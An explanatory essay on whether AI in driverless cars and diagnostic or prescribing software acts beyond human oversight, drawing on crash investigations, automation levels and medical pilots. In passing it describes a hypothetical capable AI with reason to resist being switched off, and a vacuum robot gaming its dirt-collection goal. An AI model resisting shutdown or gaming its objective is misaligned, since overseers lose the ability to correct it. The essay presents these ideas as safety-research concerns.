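# The Concern That AI in Cars and Medical Diagnosis Acts Without Human Oversight or a Grasp of Human Values

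## What the concern says and where it comes from

Self-driving cars and diagnostic programs are the two usual examples in the argument that artificial intelligence (AI) now makes serious decisions without human oversight or any grasp of what people care about. Human oversight here means a person's actual ability to notice that a system is going wrong and change what it does in time. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on for about 20 feet at 7 mph with the woman underneath, Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported. In the medical example, a person types symptoms into an AI symptom checker and gets a single answer instead of the hundreds of links a web search would return. WVXU's *AI symptom checkers make getting a diagnosis easy* (2026)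 reports that it is often unclear how the private company behind the tool trained it.

People who hold the concern rarely set it out step by step. Set out, it has four premises:

1. These systems take serious decisions, and no person is able to step in in time.
2. People cannot fully explain or predict the decisions.
3. Developers have not built the systems to respect the values at stake.
4. The systems' conduct can therefore depart from human norms and do harm before anyone corrects it.

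A human norm is a standard of human conduct, but the term covers three different things: what people usually do, what the rules require and what someone could justify. People who hold this concern conclude that society must require oversight, explanation and accountability, which are recurring demands in the guidelines and laws known as responsible AI.

The timing premise looks strongest on the road. At 70 mph, a car covers about 100 feet every second. In October 2026, a Tesla traveling at about that speed in self-driving mode, with a driver in the seat, hit and killed a 71-year-old man who had walked onto a freeway in Vallejo, California. Police reviewed the dashboard video and found that the car braked and swerved but still hit him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026). The crash is limited evidence for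 the premise, because it happened at 2:35 a.m. and an unaided driver might well have hit him too.

In medicine there is usually time for a doctor to review a decision, so the concern is whether AI should be allowed to act without that review. Early in 2026 Utah launched a programme in which AI handles prescription refills. The Star's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes the resulting debate over tasks that only doctors could perform until now. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) polled LinkedIn followers on when the US drug regulator might let AI prescribe without human intervention. Of the 348 who answered, 36% said never and 34% said within two to five years. The important threshold, which Liu and Liu (2026) identify in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, is the point at which software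 may carry out an order that nobody has authorised for that particular patient.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, argue that even the programmer may find a learning system's decisions hard to explain or predict, and that with little supervision people may notice the harm only in hindsight. The public seems to worry less about explainability than about supervision. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, sorted 6,514 Reddit discussions that raised such concerns. Of these, 31.6% were about human oversight, about 29% were about safety, and 8.6% were about explainability. The sample included only people already talking about the risks, so these shares show which worries came up most often but not how common worry is.

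The argument depends most on the claim that people have no time to step in, and this claim is also a weakness. If a person could always step in, an odd or badly aimed decision would be little more than a nuisance. But if nobody can, a rule that puts someone in charge of stepping in achieves nothing, and the remedy has to come earlier, in design and testing, or afterwards, in liability. Pressing the first premise hard therefore undercuts the first demand. The four premises also don't compare the machine with the driver or doctor it replaces. They are all consistent with a car that departs from human norms but kills fewer people than human drivers do.

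### A narrow claim and a broad one

The concern can refer to either of two claims. The narrow claim is about systems now in use, such as robotaxis and retinal scanners. The broad claim is that AI capability in general is outrunning people's ability to control it, with a machine far more intelligent than its makers as the extreme case. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler distinguishes the two. He grants that a superintelligence with goals of its own causes the greatest unease, but thinks there is "arguably a more pressing concern" about the vehicles, weapons and medical assistants to which people already hand over control. Those systems are autonomous only in the mild sense that they can carry out a task, including its decisions, without needing a person to approve each step. This doesn't require a life-plan or a will of their own.

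Evidence about the AI now used in cars and clinics does not transfer easily to claims about superintelligence, or the other way around. The Cruise crash is evidence about Cruise's collision software, but it reveals very little about superintelligence. Similarly, a good argument that superintelligence would be uncontrollable is not a reason for a clinic to stop using its retinal scanner.

### How the machines work

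A driverless car repeats the same steps many times a second. Cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser light, scan the surroundings. Software trained on labelled examples turns those readings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead or a parked van. Another component, trained on recorded traffic, estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A planner then scores possible paths on things like collision risk, compliance with traffic rules and passenger comfort, and the car follows the path with the best score until the next cycle.

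With a design like this, engineers can often trace where a mistake came in. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software then sent a query to remote assistance, staff who answer a driverless car's questions from a distance but do not steer it moment by moment, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US accident investigator NTSB, an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. A person had time to step in but supplied the wrong fact. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. According to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, Waymo has told a US senator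 that its cars may accept or reject what remote staff suggest, which makes it harder still to tell who was overseeing whom.

Newer designs replace some or all of these stages with one network trained end to end. The network takes in recorded camera footage, and training adjusts its internal numbers until the path it produces is close to the one a human driver took. It can learn habits, good and bad, that no engineer wrote down. It may lack a list of objects or a set of scored alternatives to inspect afterwards, so the second premise applies more strongly to these cars than to older ones.

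Diagnostic AI is software that infers a disease, its severity or a treatment from patient data. Much of it consists of trained classifiers. For example, developers collect thousands of photographs of retinas, doctors mark the ones that show diabetic eye disease, and training adjusts the program until it gives diseased eyes high scores and healthy eyes low ones. To get from a score to a diagnosis, somebody has to choose a threshold, and the program flags every patient who scores above it.

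A doctor quoted in Gulf News' *AI-powered diagnosis* cites a trial in which an AI program for diabetic eye disease flagged 87.2% of patients who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't (its specificity). If 1,000 people are screened and 100 have the disease, the program catches about 87 of them and misses 13. It also flags about 84 of the 900 healthy people, so nearly half of those it flags don't have the disease. Lowering the threshold for flagging a patient would miss fewer sick people but flag more healthy ones, and raising it would do the opposite. Facts alone don't settle which mistake is worse, so whoever set the threshold before screening began made a value judgement.

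Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden explains in Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* that most AI medical products are also "locked". They stop learning once regulators approve them, and any improvement requires retraining and new validation. A locked classifier will normally give the same image the same score every time, even if nobody can say what in the image produced it. Its scores can therefore be predictable without being explainable, but the second premise treats the two as the same.

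Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, then tune them to give useful answers. A patient or doctor describes a case, and the model writes advice in ordinary prose. The model has no single threshold that someone can set, and describing the same complaint in other words may bring a different answer. Raw accuracy is no longer the obvious weak point of diagnostic AI. The physician Rajiva Gupta writes in Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that an autonomous system called MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases in a 2026 test, compared with 78.1% for physicians. However, the test used simulated health records, and real patients can have several illnesses at once and preferences of their own.

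### Wiener, Samuel and the 2015 letter

Most of the concern is older than AI in cars and medical diagnosis. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), raised it in the journal *Science* in May 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* warns that machines act much faster than people, so people may understand what a machine has done only long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. Wiener (1960) compared this to driving an ordinary car that hits a wall before the driver can react. His real case was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it.

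Wiener saw that stopping a machine takes information as well as power. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but still falls over, because the brain gets no information about the body's position. Similarly, an operator with a working off-switch may not know when to use it. Wiener also worried that machines would follow their instructions too literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. If we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His article already contains the concern's premises about timing, understanding and values, and he demanded that our understanding of machines keep pace with their performance.

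Newspapers treated Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who had imagined machines taking over, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. That September, Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the company's checkers program, replied, also in *Science*. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. In his view, any intentions a machine seems to have belong to the programmer or follow from the programmer's rules. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Reviewing an earlier and calmer Wiener paper, Samuel (1981) still judged the later fears largely unjustified and attributed them to an "almost paranoid obsession".

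Samuel's reply is effective against the view that machines have a will, but much less so against Wiener, whose bottle factory does exactly what its owner told it to do. The Cruise crash supports both men's points. According to the company's own filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car stopped and then attempted to pull over (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*). Cruise's engineers had built in that response, so Samuel was right about where it came from, but nobody wanted it with a woman under the car. His picture of rules that a programmer specifies in advance fits less well now that so much of a system's behaviour comes from training data.

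In January 2015 an open letter revived the concern as a research programme. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reported that more than 70 researchers had signed. The Future of Life Institute's page for *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) now lists more than 11,000 signatures. Stephen Hawking signed, as did the heads of several leading AI laboratories. The letter's central request was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Wiener had used fairy tales to make the same point.

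Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the technical agenda behind the letter in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. They explain why even a mathematical proof of good behaviour would not guarantee it in practice. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The system can still misbehave if φ is false in the real world or ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a wrong ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible, which dumps its dirt out and picks it up again. Cruise's pull-over looks more like a case of a false φ, since leaving the traffic lane after a crash is sensible as long as nobody is under the car.

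Russell and his co-authors also separate the narrow claim from the broad one in their agenda. Their short-term priorities include liability for self-driving cars and ways of passing control between a vehicle and a person. Their long-term priorities include a problem that no current car poses. A very capable system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. The broad claim has since become a demand to stop, as in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The statement, which has about 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

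### Why cars and medicine

The concern could have paired cars with weapons instead of medical diagnosis. Russell and colleagues name vehicles and weapons when they discuss human control, and Wheeler's main examples are the same two. But weapons are supposed to do harm, so arguments about autonomous weapons soon become arguments about whether they should exist at all. Cars and diagnostic programs are supposed to save people. About 40,000 people a year were dying on US roads when Russell and colleagues published their 2015 agenda, which remarked that a carmaker who halved the figure might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. Refusing to use these machines would also lead to deaths, so the question of whether to use them stays open, which suits an argument about oversight.

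Driving and medical diagnosis both require a licence when a person does them, so there is a human standard for judging the machine, and mistakes in either can injure particular people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues contrast this with ordinary software, where a failure produces an error page. The two cases differ most in time and consent. A car's supervisor has seconds at best to step in, and pedestrians never agreed to take part, whereas a doctor usually has hours or days to check a diagnosis that the patient asked for. If doctors with time to check still miss the machine's mistakes, lack of time cannot fully explain why oversight fails.

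## What it means for a car or a diagnostic program to act on its own

In the mild engineering sense, a machine is autonomous if nobody has to approve each step of its task. Automation is the wider idea of a machine doing work that people used to do. A washing machine automates laundry by following a fixed sequence, while a driverless car chooses its path as it goes.

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, grants that learning systems run more independently of their programmers than coffee machines do, but finds no absolute line between automation and autonomy. SAE International, the engineering association behind the standard terms for driving automation, avoids the word "autonomous". Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) explains that roboticists first used the word for systems able to decide independently,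 and that people later stretched it to cover anything automated. The word also leaves unclear whether a car needs outside help. By SAE's reasoning, "cooperative" would better describe a robotaxi that needs instructions from remote staff, because it is not self-sufficient.

In AI textbooks, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, and its goals come from outside. Philosophers, as Spiegel explains, usually expect an agent to have intentions and goals of its own, and to have thought about them. A robotaxi meets the textbook definition but not the philosophers' one, because a passenger chose the destination and engineers settled what counts as a good path.

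Moral autonomy is the most demanding form of autonomy. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies' *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), written by advisers to the European Commission, defines it as people's capacity to set their own rules and choose their own purposes. On that definition, no machine, however advanced, is autonomous "in the original ethical sense", and nobody can shift moral responsibility onto one. In *When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022), Verdicchio and Perin argue that AI systems cannot be responsible because a responsible agent must be able to decide and be aware that the decision is its own, and AI systems lack this awareness. Other philosophers, including Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, think a machine could be a moral agent without having a mind.

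The concern about cars and medicine doesn't depend on who is right in that argument, because a robotaxi with no inner life can still run someone over before anyone can brake. The European group also infers from human dignity that people must be able to intervene in matters that concern them, which is harder to accept as a general rule. Automatic emergency braking works without the driver's approval, and drivers would be less safe if they had to approve it first. Machines' lack of moral autonomy is a good reason to look for the people responsible, but it doesn't settle how much those people should supervise.

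### The six driving levels

SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to which parts of driving the system takes over. The driving task consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road, but not deciding where to go. Fallback is the response required when the system fails or the car is about to leave the conditions it was built for, which SAE calls the operational design domain. Those conditions can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the part of town.

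| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Limited |
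| 5: full | System | System | System | Wherever a typical skilled driver could drive |

Levels 2 and 3 differ in whether the driver or the system monitors the road. A Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but it cannot recognise some hazards and may fail without warning, so the driver has to watch all the time. In SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the levels, says that a person using General Motors' Super Cruise is still driving, because something might fall off the truck in front. At Level 3 the system monitors the road, and the person in the driver's seat may look away but has to take over when the car signals them to.

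Unlike a Level 3 car, a Level 4 car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop if something breaks or it reaches the limit of its permitted conditions. Nobody in the car has to respond, so the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and can go to sleep. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the car can drive.

Wendling says that handing control to a person in the middle of an emergency "doesn't make sense", so a Level 3 car has to deal with the emergency itself and hand over afterwards. From Level 3 upwards, then, the car by definition makes the split-second decisions. The designers left the human out of those moments on purpose, because a person who has been reading cannot do anything useful in half a second.

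A car's automation level records what its manufacturer intended, including who is supposed to be watching, but not whether anyone is. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International accepts that no set of tests could verify it conclusively. If the person responsible for fallback at Level 3 falls asleep, the car is still at Level 3 and that person is still responsible. A higher level also does not mean better technology. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, but they follow fixed courses behind barriers, which is a much easier problem than Level 3 driving in traffic and bad weather.

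### A ladder for medicine

The same approach works for diagnostic AI, by asking how much of the decision the clinician still makes. It gives four rungs:

1. **The program flags.** It marks something for a clinician to examine. CaRi-Heart, for example, measures inflammation around the heart from CT scans and estimates the risk of heart disease. A clinician checks the image and chooses the treatment.
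2. **The program recommends.** It proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and nothing happens until a clinician agrees.
3. **The program decides unless overruled.** Its decision takes effect, but a clinician looks at every case and can reverse it.
4. **The program decides alone.** Its decision takes effect, and no clinician routinely looks at the case.

The National Engineering Policy Centre's *Towards autonomous systems in healthcare* (2023), a British study, counts a tool as automated rather than autonomous if a clinician has to confirm its output, which puts the boundary between recommending and deciding. It also held that no healthcare system was yet operating autonomously in complex environments. This was true only because the claim was limited to complex environments, since American clinics already had an eye-screening device that gave results without a doctor.

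Medicine also has its own version of the operational design domain. A program may be allowed to decide alone about one disease in one group of patients, and about nothing else. Its level of autonomy by itself is therefore a poor guide to the danger. A program that decides alone about acne cream may be less worrying than one that only recommends stroke treatment to a doctor who has just a few minutes to accept or reject the advice.

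### Four questions for six systems

A level or rung on a scale of automation describes roles. To find out whether a person could correct a particular system in practice, it is more useful to ask who decides, who acts, who can stop it and how long they have.

| System | Who decides | Who acts | Who can stop it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car | Software, with the driver correcting it | The car | The driver | Seconds at most |
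| Waymo robotaxi | Software | The car | A passenger can ask it to pull over | Seconds in traffic |
| Tesla Cybercab | Software | The car | A passenger, with an emergency button | Seconds in traffic |
| IDx-DR | Software | Clinic staff, who refer the patient or book another screening | A doctor or patient who wants a second examination | Usually weeks or months |
| Doctronic | Software, renewing a doctor's earlier prescription | A pharmacy | A pharmacist, doctor or patient | Usually days |
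| Nolla | Software | A pharmacy | A reviewing doctor, pharmacist or patient | Days to weeks |

The Level 2 car is the only vehicle here with a person whose job is to correct it. Passengers in a Waymo have no driving role. Remote staff can answer queries from the car, as the agent in Michigan did about the school bus, but this helps only if the car has time to wait for the reply. At 7 mph a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds, which is roughly how long a remote worker would have had to realize that there was a woman under the Cruise car.

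Tesla's Cybercab goes further, because the two-seat robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals for a passenger to take over with. Tesla put more than 40 of them into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích* (2026), a Czech report. It adds that an emergency button stops the car and connects the passenger to an operator. If a passenger takes a second and a half to notice a danger and press the button, a car going 30 mph travels 66 feet before it starts to brake. By November, about 573 Cybercabs were on the road in Austin, with no major incidents in just over two months, according to International Business Times Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab* (2026). Two months with a few hundred cars is too little driving to show much about rare, fatal crashes.

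NHTSA opened an audit on the day the service began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the audit will examine the process and data Tesla relied on when it certified that the car meets federal safety standards. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks afterwards. One of the standards requires brakes that work by a foot control. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that the agency asked whether Tesla could have certified the car with driver controls temporarily installed and then removed them. Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026) reports that Amazon's Zoox, which also runs a robotaxi without a steering wheel, received an exemption in July. The exemption limits Zoox to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla says it needs no exemption because the Cybercab meets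 every standard. It answered NHTSA on October 30 and asked the agency to keep its full answer confidential. The audit was still open in early December.

The Cybercab audit checks whether the vehicle complies with equipment and performance standards, several of which assume a human driver. Passing it would not show that the Cybercab drives well. NHTSA has separate investigations into Tesla's driving software, including one into crashes in fog and sun glare and another into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, according to ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026).

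Private ownership raises another difficulty because an owner has no control room. Tesla planned to sell a few Cybercabs to the public in December 2026. On December 3 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company had not finished the software that would let an owner rescue a stuck car, according to Levin in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*.

IDx-DR was the first well-known medical device to make decisions on its own. The US drug regulator, the FDA, authorised it in April 2018 to look for diabetic eye disease in clinics with no eye specialist. A staff member photographs the retinas, and the program either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result, which is the closest medical equivalent to a car alerting someone to take over.

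The sensitivity and specificity that the doctor in Gulf News quoted come from IDx-DR's trial. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the device, and colleagues recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at 10 American primary-care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after brief training. The researchers compared the program's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which worked from more detailed images. They had set minimum targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity beforehand, and the device exceeded both. The trial is good evidence that the program works in the setting where clinics would use it, but it did not test what happened to patients afterwards.

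If IDx-DR wrongly clears a patient, a doctor could correct the mistake over a period of up to a year, but nobody has a reason to check because the result was reassuring. A specialist catches a wrong referral on finding that the eye is healthy.

Utah's prescribing pilots go beyond diagnosis to treatment. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that doctors have already written, so it decides whether a drug is still right for the patient. That decision can be serious, because the patient's kidneys may have got worse since the doctor prescribed the drug, or another doctor may have added one that is unsafe to take with it. The state's medical licensing board protested that nobody had consulted it and warned that the pilot put residents at risk. Utah kept the programme but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay (2026).

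Nolla's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, also lets the software choose the initial treatment. Patients scan their faces with an app and fill in their medical history. The program scores the acne, picks one of eight creams, gels or similar treatments and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Utah suspended its requirement for a licensed prescriber to allow this. Each prescription still carries a clinician's name, although no clinician wrote it. Nobody authorised the order for that patient, which is the threshold Liu and Liu identified.

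Nolla moves in stages from recommending prescriptions to deciding alone for most patients. A doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescriptions and a doctor can overrule them in a weekly review. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% once a month.

The monthly checks in the final stage are a reasonable way to find a fault in the software but a poor way to protect any one patient from it. Suppose the doctor checks exactly 10% of cases at random and recognises every error. If a mistake affects one patient, there is a 90% chance that no doctor will see it. If the software makes the same mistake with 22 patients, the chance that at least one appears in the sample is about 90%.

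Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, defends the arrangement by saying that the likely side effects, such as redness, dryness and peeling, are mild. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replies that an AI practising alone has to meet the same high standards as people, and doubts that it can. Wenus has the stronger argument for acne cream, where the harm is slight and usually reversible, but it would not apply to most other drugs.

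### How far the first premise is true

Driverless cars act without human oversight in an emergency. The software makes a decision that can kill someone, and no passenger, remote worker or regulator can change it in time. Level 2 cars act without oversight only if the driver turns out to be unable to supervise them.

People still control a driverless fleet, though not from moment to moment. Tesla doesn't let Cybercabs run late at night. Since May 2026 Texas has required operators of commercial driverless vehicles to hold an authorisation, which the state can restrict, suspend or withdraw if the vehicles endanger the public. NHTSA can press for a recall. These measures can prevent future crashes but can't stop one that is already happening. Anyone who demands human oversight of driverless cars needs to say whether they mean this kind of control or the ability to intervene during a crash, because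 the second isn't possible without putting a driver back in the car.

Clinicians still confirm the output of most diagnostic AI, so most of it does not act on its own. The programs that do act alone perform narrow tasks in which a mistake usually takes days or longer to do harm. Stroke is an exception because treatment decisions are urgent. Designers who leave out the doctor's check do so largely because doctors are expensive and scarce, and rarely because there is no time for it. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while an American dermatologist charges $150 to $300 a visit.

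That choice can be defensible, depending on how quickly a mistake does harm. A weekly review is soon enough for a cream that makes skin peel, but too late for a drug that could cause a fatal reaction overnight. If Utah extended the same schedule to such drugs, the first premise would be as true in medicine as it is in driving.

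## Whether a person can supervise a machine that drives

A driver can oversee a partly automated car only if they have information about the road and the software, the skill to judge that information and take over, enough time to act, the authority to make the car do something else, and a motive to keep watching when nothing seems wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues list similar requirements in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). They add that oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation has to give somebody the job and train them for it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. On authority, Liu and Xu hold in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that a person's decision must actually change what the system does.

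Oversight fails if any of the five conditions is not met. A passenger in the back of a robotaxi may see a cyclist in time and want the car to brake, but cannot reach the brake pedal.

Engineers describe supervisors by their position relative to the loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A person on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, and a person over the loop sets goals and reviews the results afterwards. The driver of a Level 2 car is on the loop, because the software revises the car's path many times a second and nobody can approve every adjustment.

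### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising an automated system is a poor role for a person. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably. They then leave people the parts they could not automate, which usually means watching for faults and taking over when one occurs.

People are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance showing that even a motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour. Taking over requires practice, which automation removes. People also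 tend to have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they face the hardest cases while out of practice.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviewed research and found that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that seldom fail, a pattern seen in air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. This can make a more reliable machine more dangerous. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 99 in 100, so that one gets through every 100,000 miles. Engineers then make the software ten times more reliable, but the driver relaxes and catches only 80 in 100. Now one mistake gets through every 50,000 miles. These numbers are invented, and whether a driver's attention falls enough to outweigh the better software on real roads depends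 on the car and the driver.

Being inside the car gives drivers a reason to watch that Mackworth's volunteers lacked, but it has not always been enough. The NTSB blamed driver inattention and overreliance on automation for Level 2 crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. In April 2024 NHTSA finished reviewing 956 reported crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. These counts show that many supervisors missed hazards they had time to deal with, though not that Autopilot drivers crash more often than other drivers.

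### The arithmetic of taking over

Before a driver acts, a car travels a distance equal to its speed multiplied by the delay. It then travels another v²/2a before stopping, where v is its speed and a is its braking rate. The table uses 0.92 g, the rate police measured at the site of the Tempe crash described below. At that rate, a car on a dry road slows by about 30 feet per second every second.

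| Speed | Distance covered in 1.5 seconds | In 3 seconds | In 6 seconds | Extra distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 55 feet | 110 feet | 220 feet | 23 feet |
| 45 mph | 99 feet | 198 feet | 396 feet | 74 feet |
| 70 mph | 154 feet | 308 feet | 616 feet | 178 feet |

A driver at 70 mph who takes three seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake needs 486 feet to stop, and covers most of that distance before touching the pedal.

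Drivers may need more than three seconds to take back control. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take over from an automated car at motorway speed. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, and were generally slower if they had been reading. There was no emergency, so they had no reason to hurry. But even a driver who takes the wheel in two seconds may not yet know what is in the next lane.

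### Tempe, second by second

On March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV run by Uber's self-driving division was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and one operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it went wrong. Just before 10 p.m., a 49-year-old woman began pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data.

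| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Its prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
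| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the SUV's lane, so it planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path, an emergency, but it held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | It sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |

The SUV hit her at 39 mph, and she died.

The software had detected her in plenty of time but could not predict where she was going. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier movements, but discarded those whenever it changed the object's classification, as it repeatedly did with her. Uber had also not programmed it to consider that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross the road. It might still have predicted the crossing from her speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it did not.

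Uber knew that people crossed there away from crosswalks, but its software did not account for this. Its vehicles had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers. Uber had also used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for them.

The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently, so they had the software wait whenever a hazard called for hard braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but nothing alerted the operator that the delay had started. The SUV travelled about 60 feet during the delay. After it, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the crash entirely, so it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Full braking at the start of the delay would have cut the impact speed to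 roughly 20 mph, even if the brakes took 0.3 seconds to engage.

All of this relied on the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the SUV was moving looking down toward where she had put it, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Six seconds before impact she looked down again. She looked up with about one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman.

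The Tempe operator had nearly everything she needed to oversee the car. She had trained for the job and had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The steering wheel and brakes worked, and nothing blocked her view. A police officer later saw a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet under the same street lighting, although the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew to look. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. The distances support this estimate, since the SUV came out of a curve 243 feet from the pedestrian and needed only about 70 feet to stop. The crash is therefore good evidence for Bainbridge's argument, but it does little to show that driving software acts too fast for people to intervene.

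The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and prosecutors later charged her. But the problem went beyond one employee. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year, even though its managers seldom checked the video from inside the vehicles. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her video before the crash.

Uber had removed other safeguards. About five months earlier it had gone from two operators per vehicle to one, which let it run more vehicles. It also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed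 perfect sensors and was assessing its own product, but the British firm Thatcham Research got a similar result on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Uber had technical or commercial reasons for each choice, but together they made the last safeguard a person who had almost nothing to do.

### What remote staff do

Robotaxi companies avoid the vigilance problem by not asking anyone to watch the road. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They wait for a request from the software, answer it and return to a pool. In the terms used above, they are in the loop for a few seconds at a time.

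In letters to the US senator Edward Markey in early 2026, seven companies described how their staff help driverless vehicles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares the staff who help Aurora's trucks with the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo's staff handle requests that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way around an obstacle. At Motional, the software may propose a plan for getting past a blocked pick-up area, and an agent approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row.

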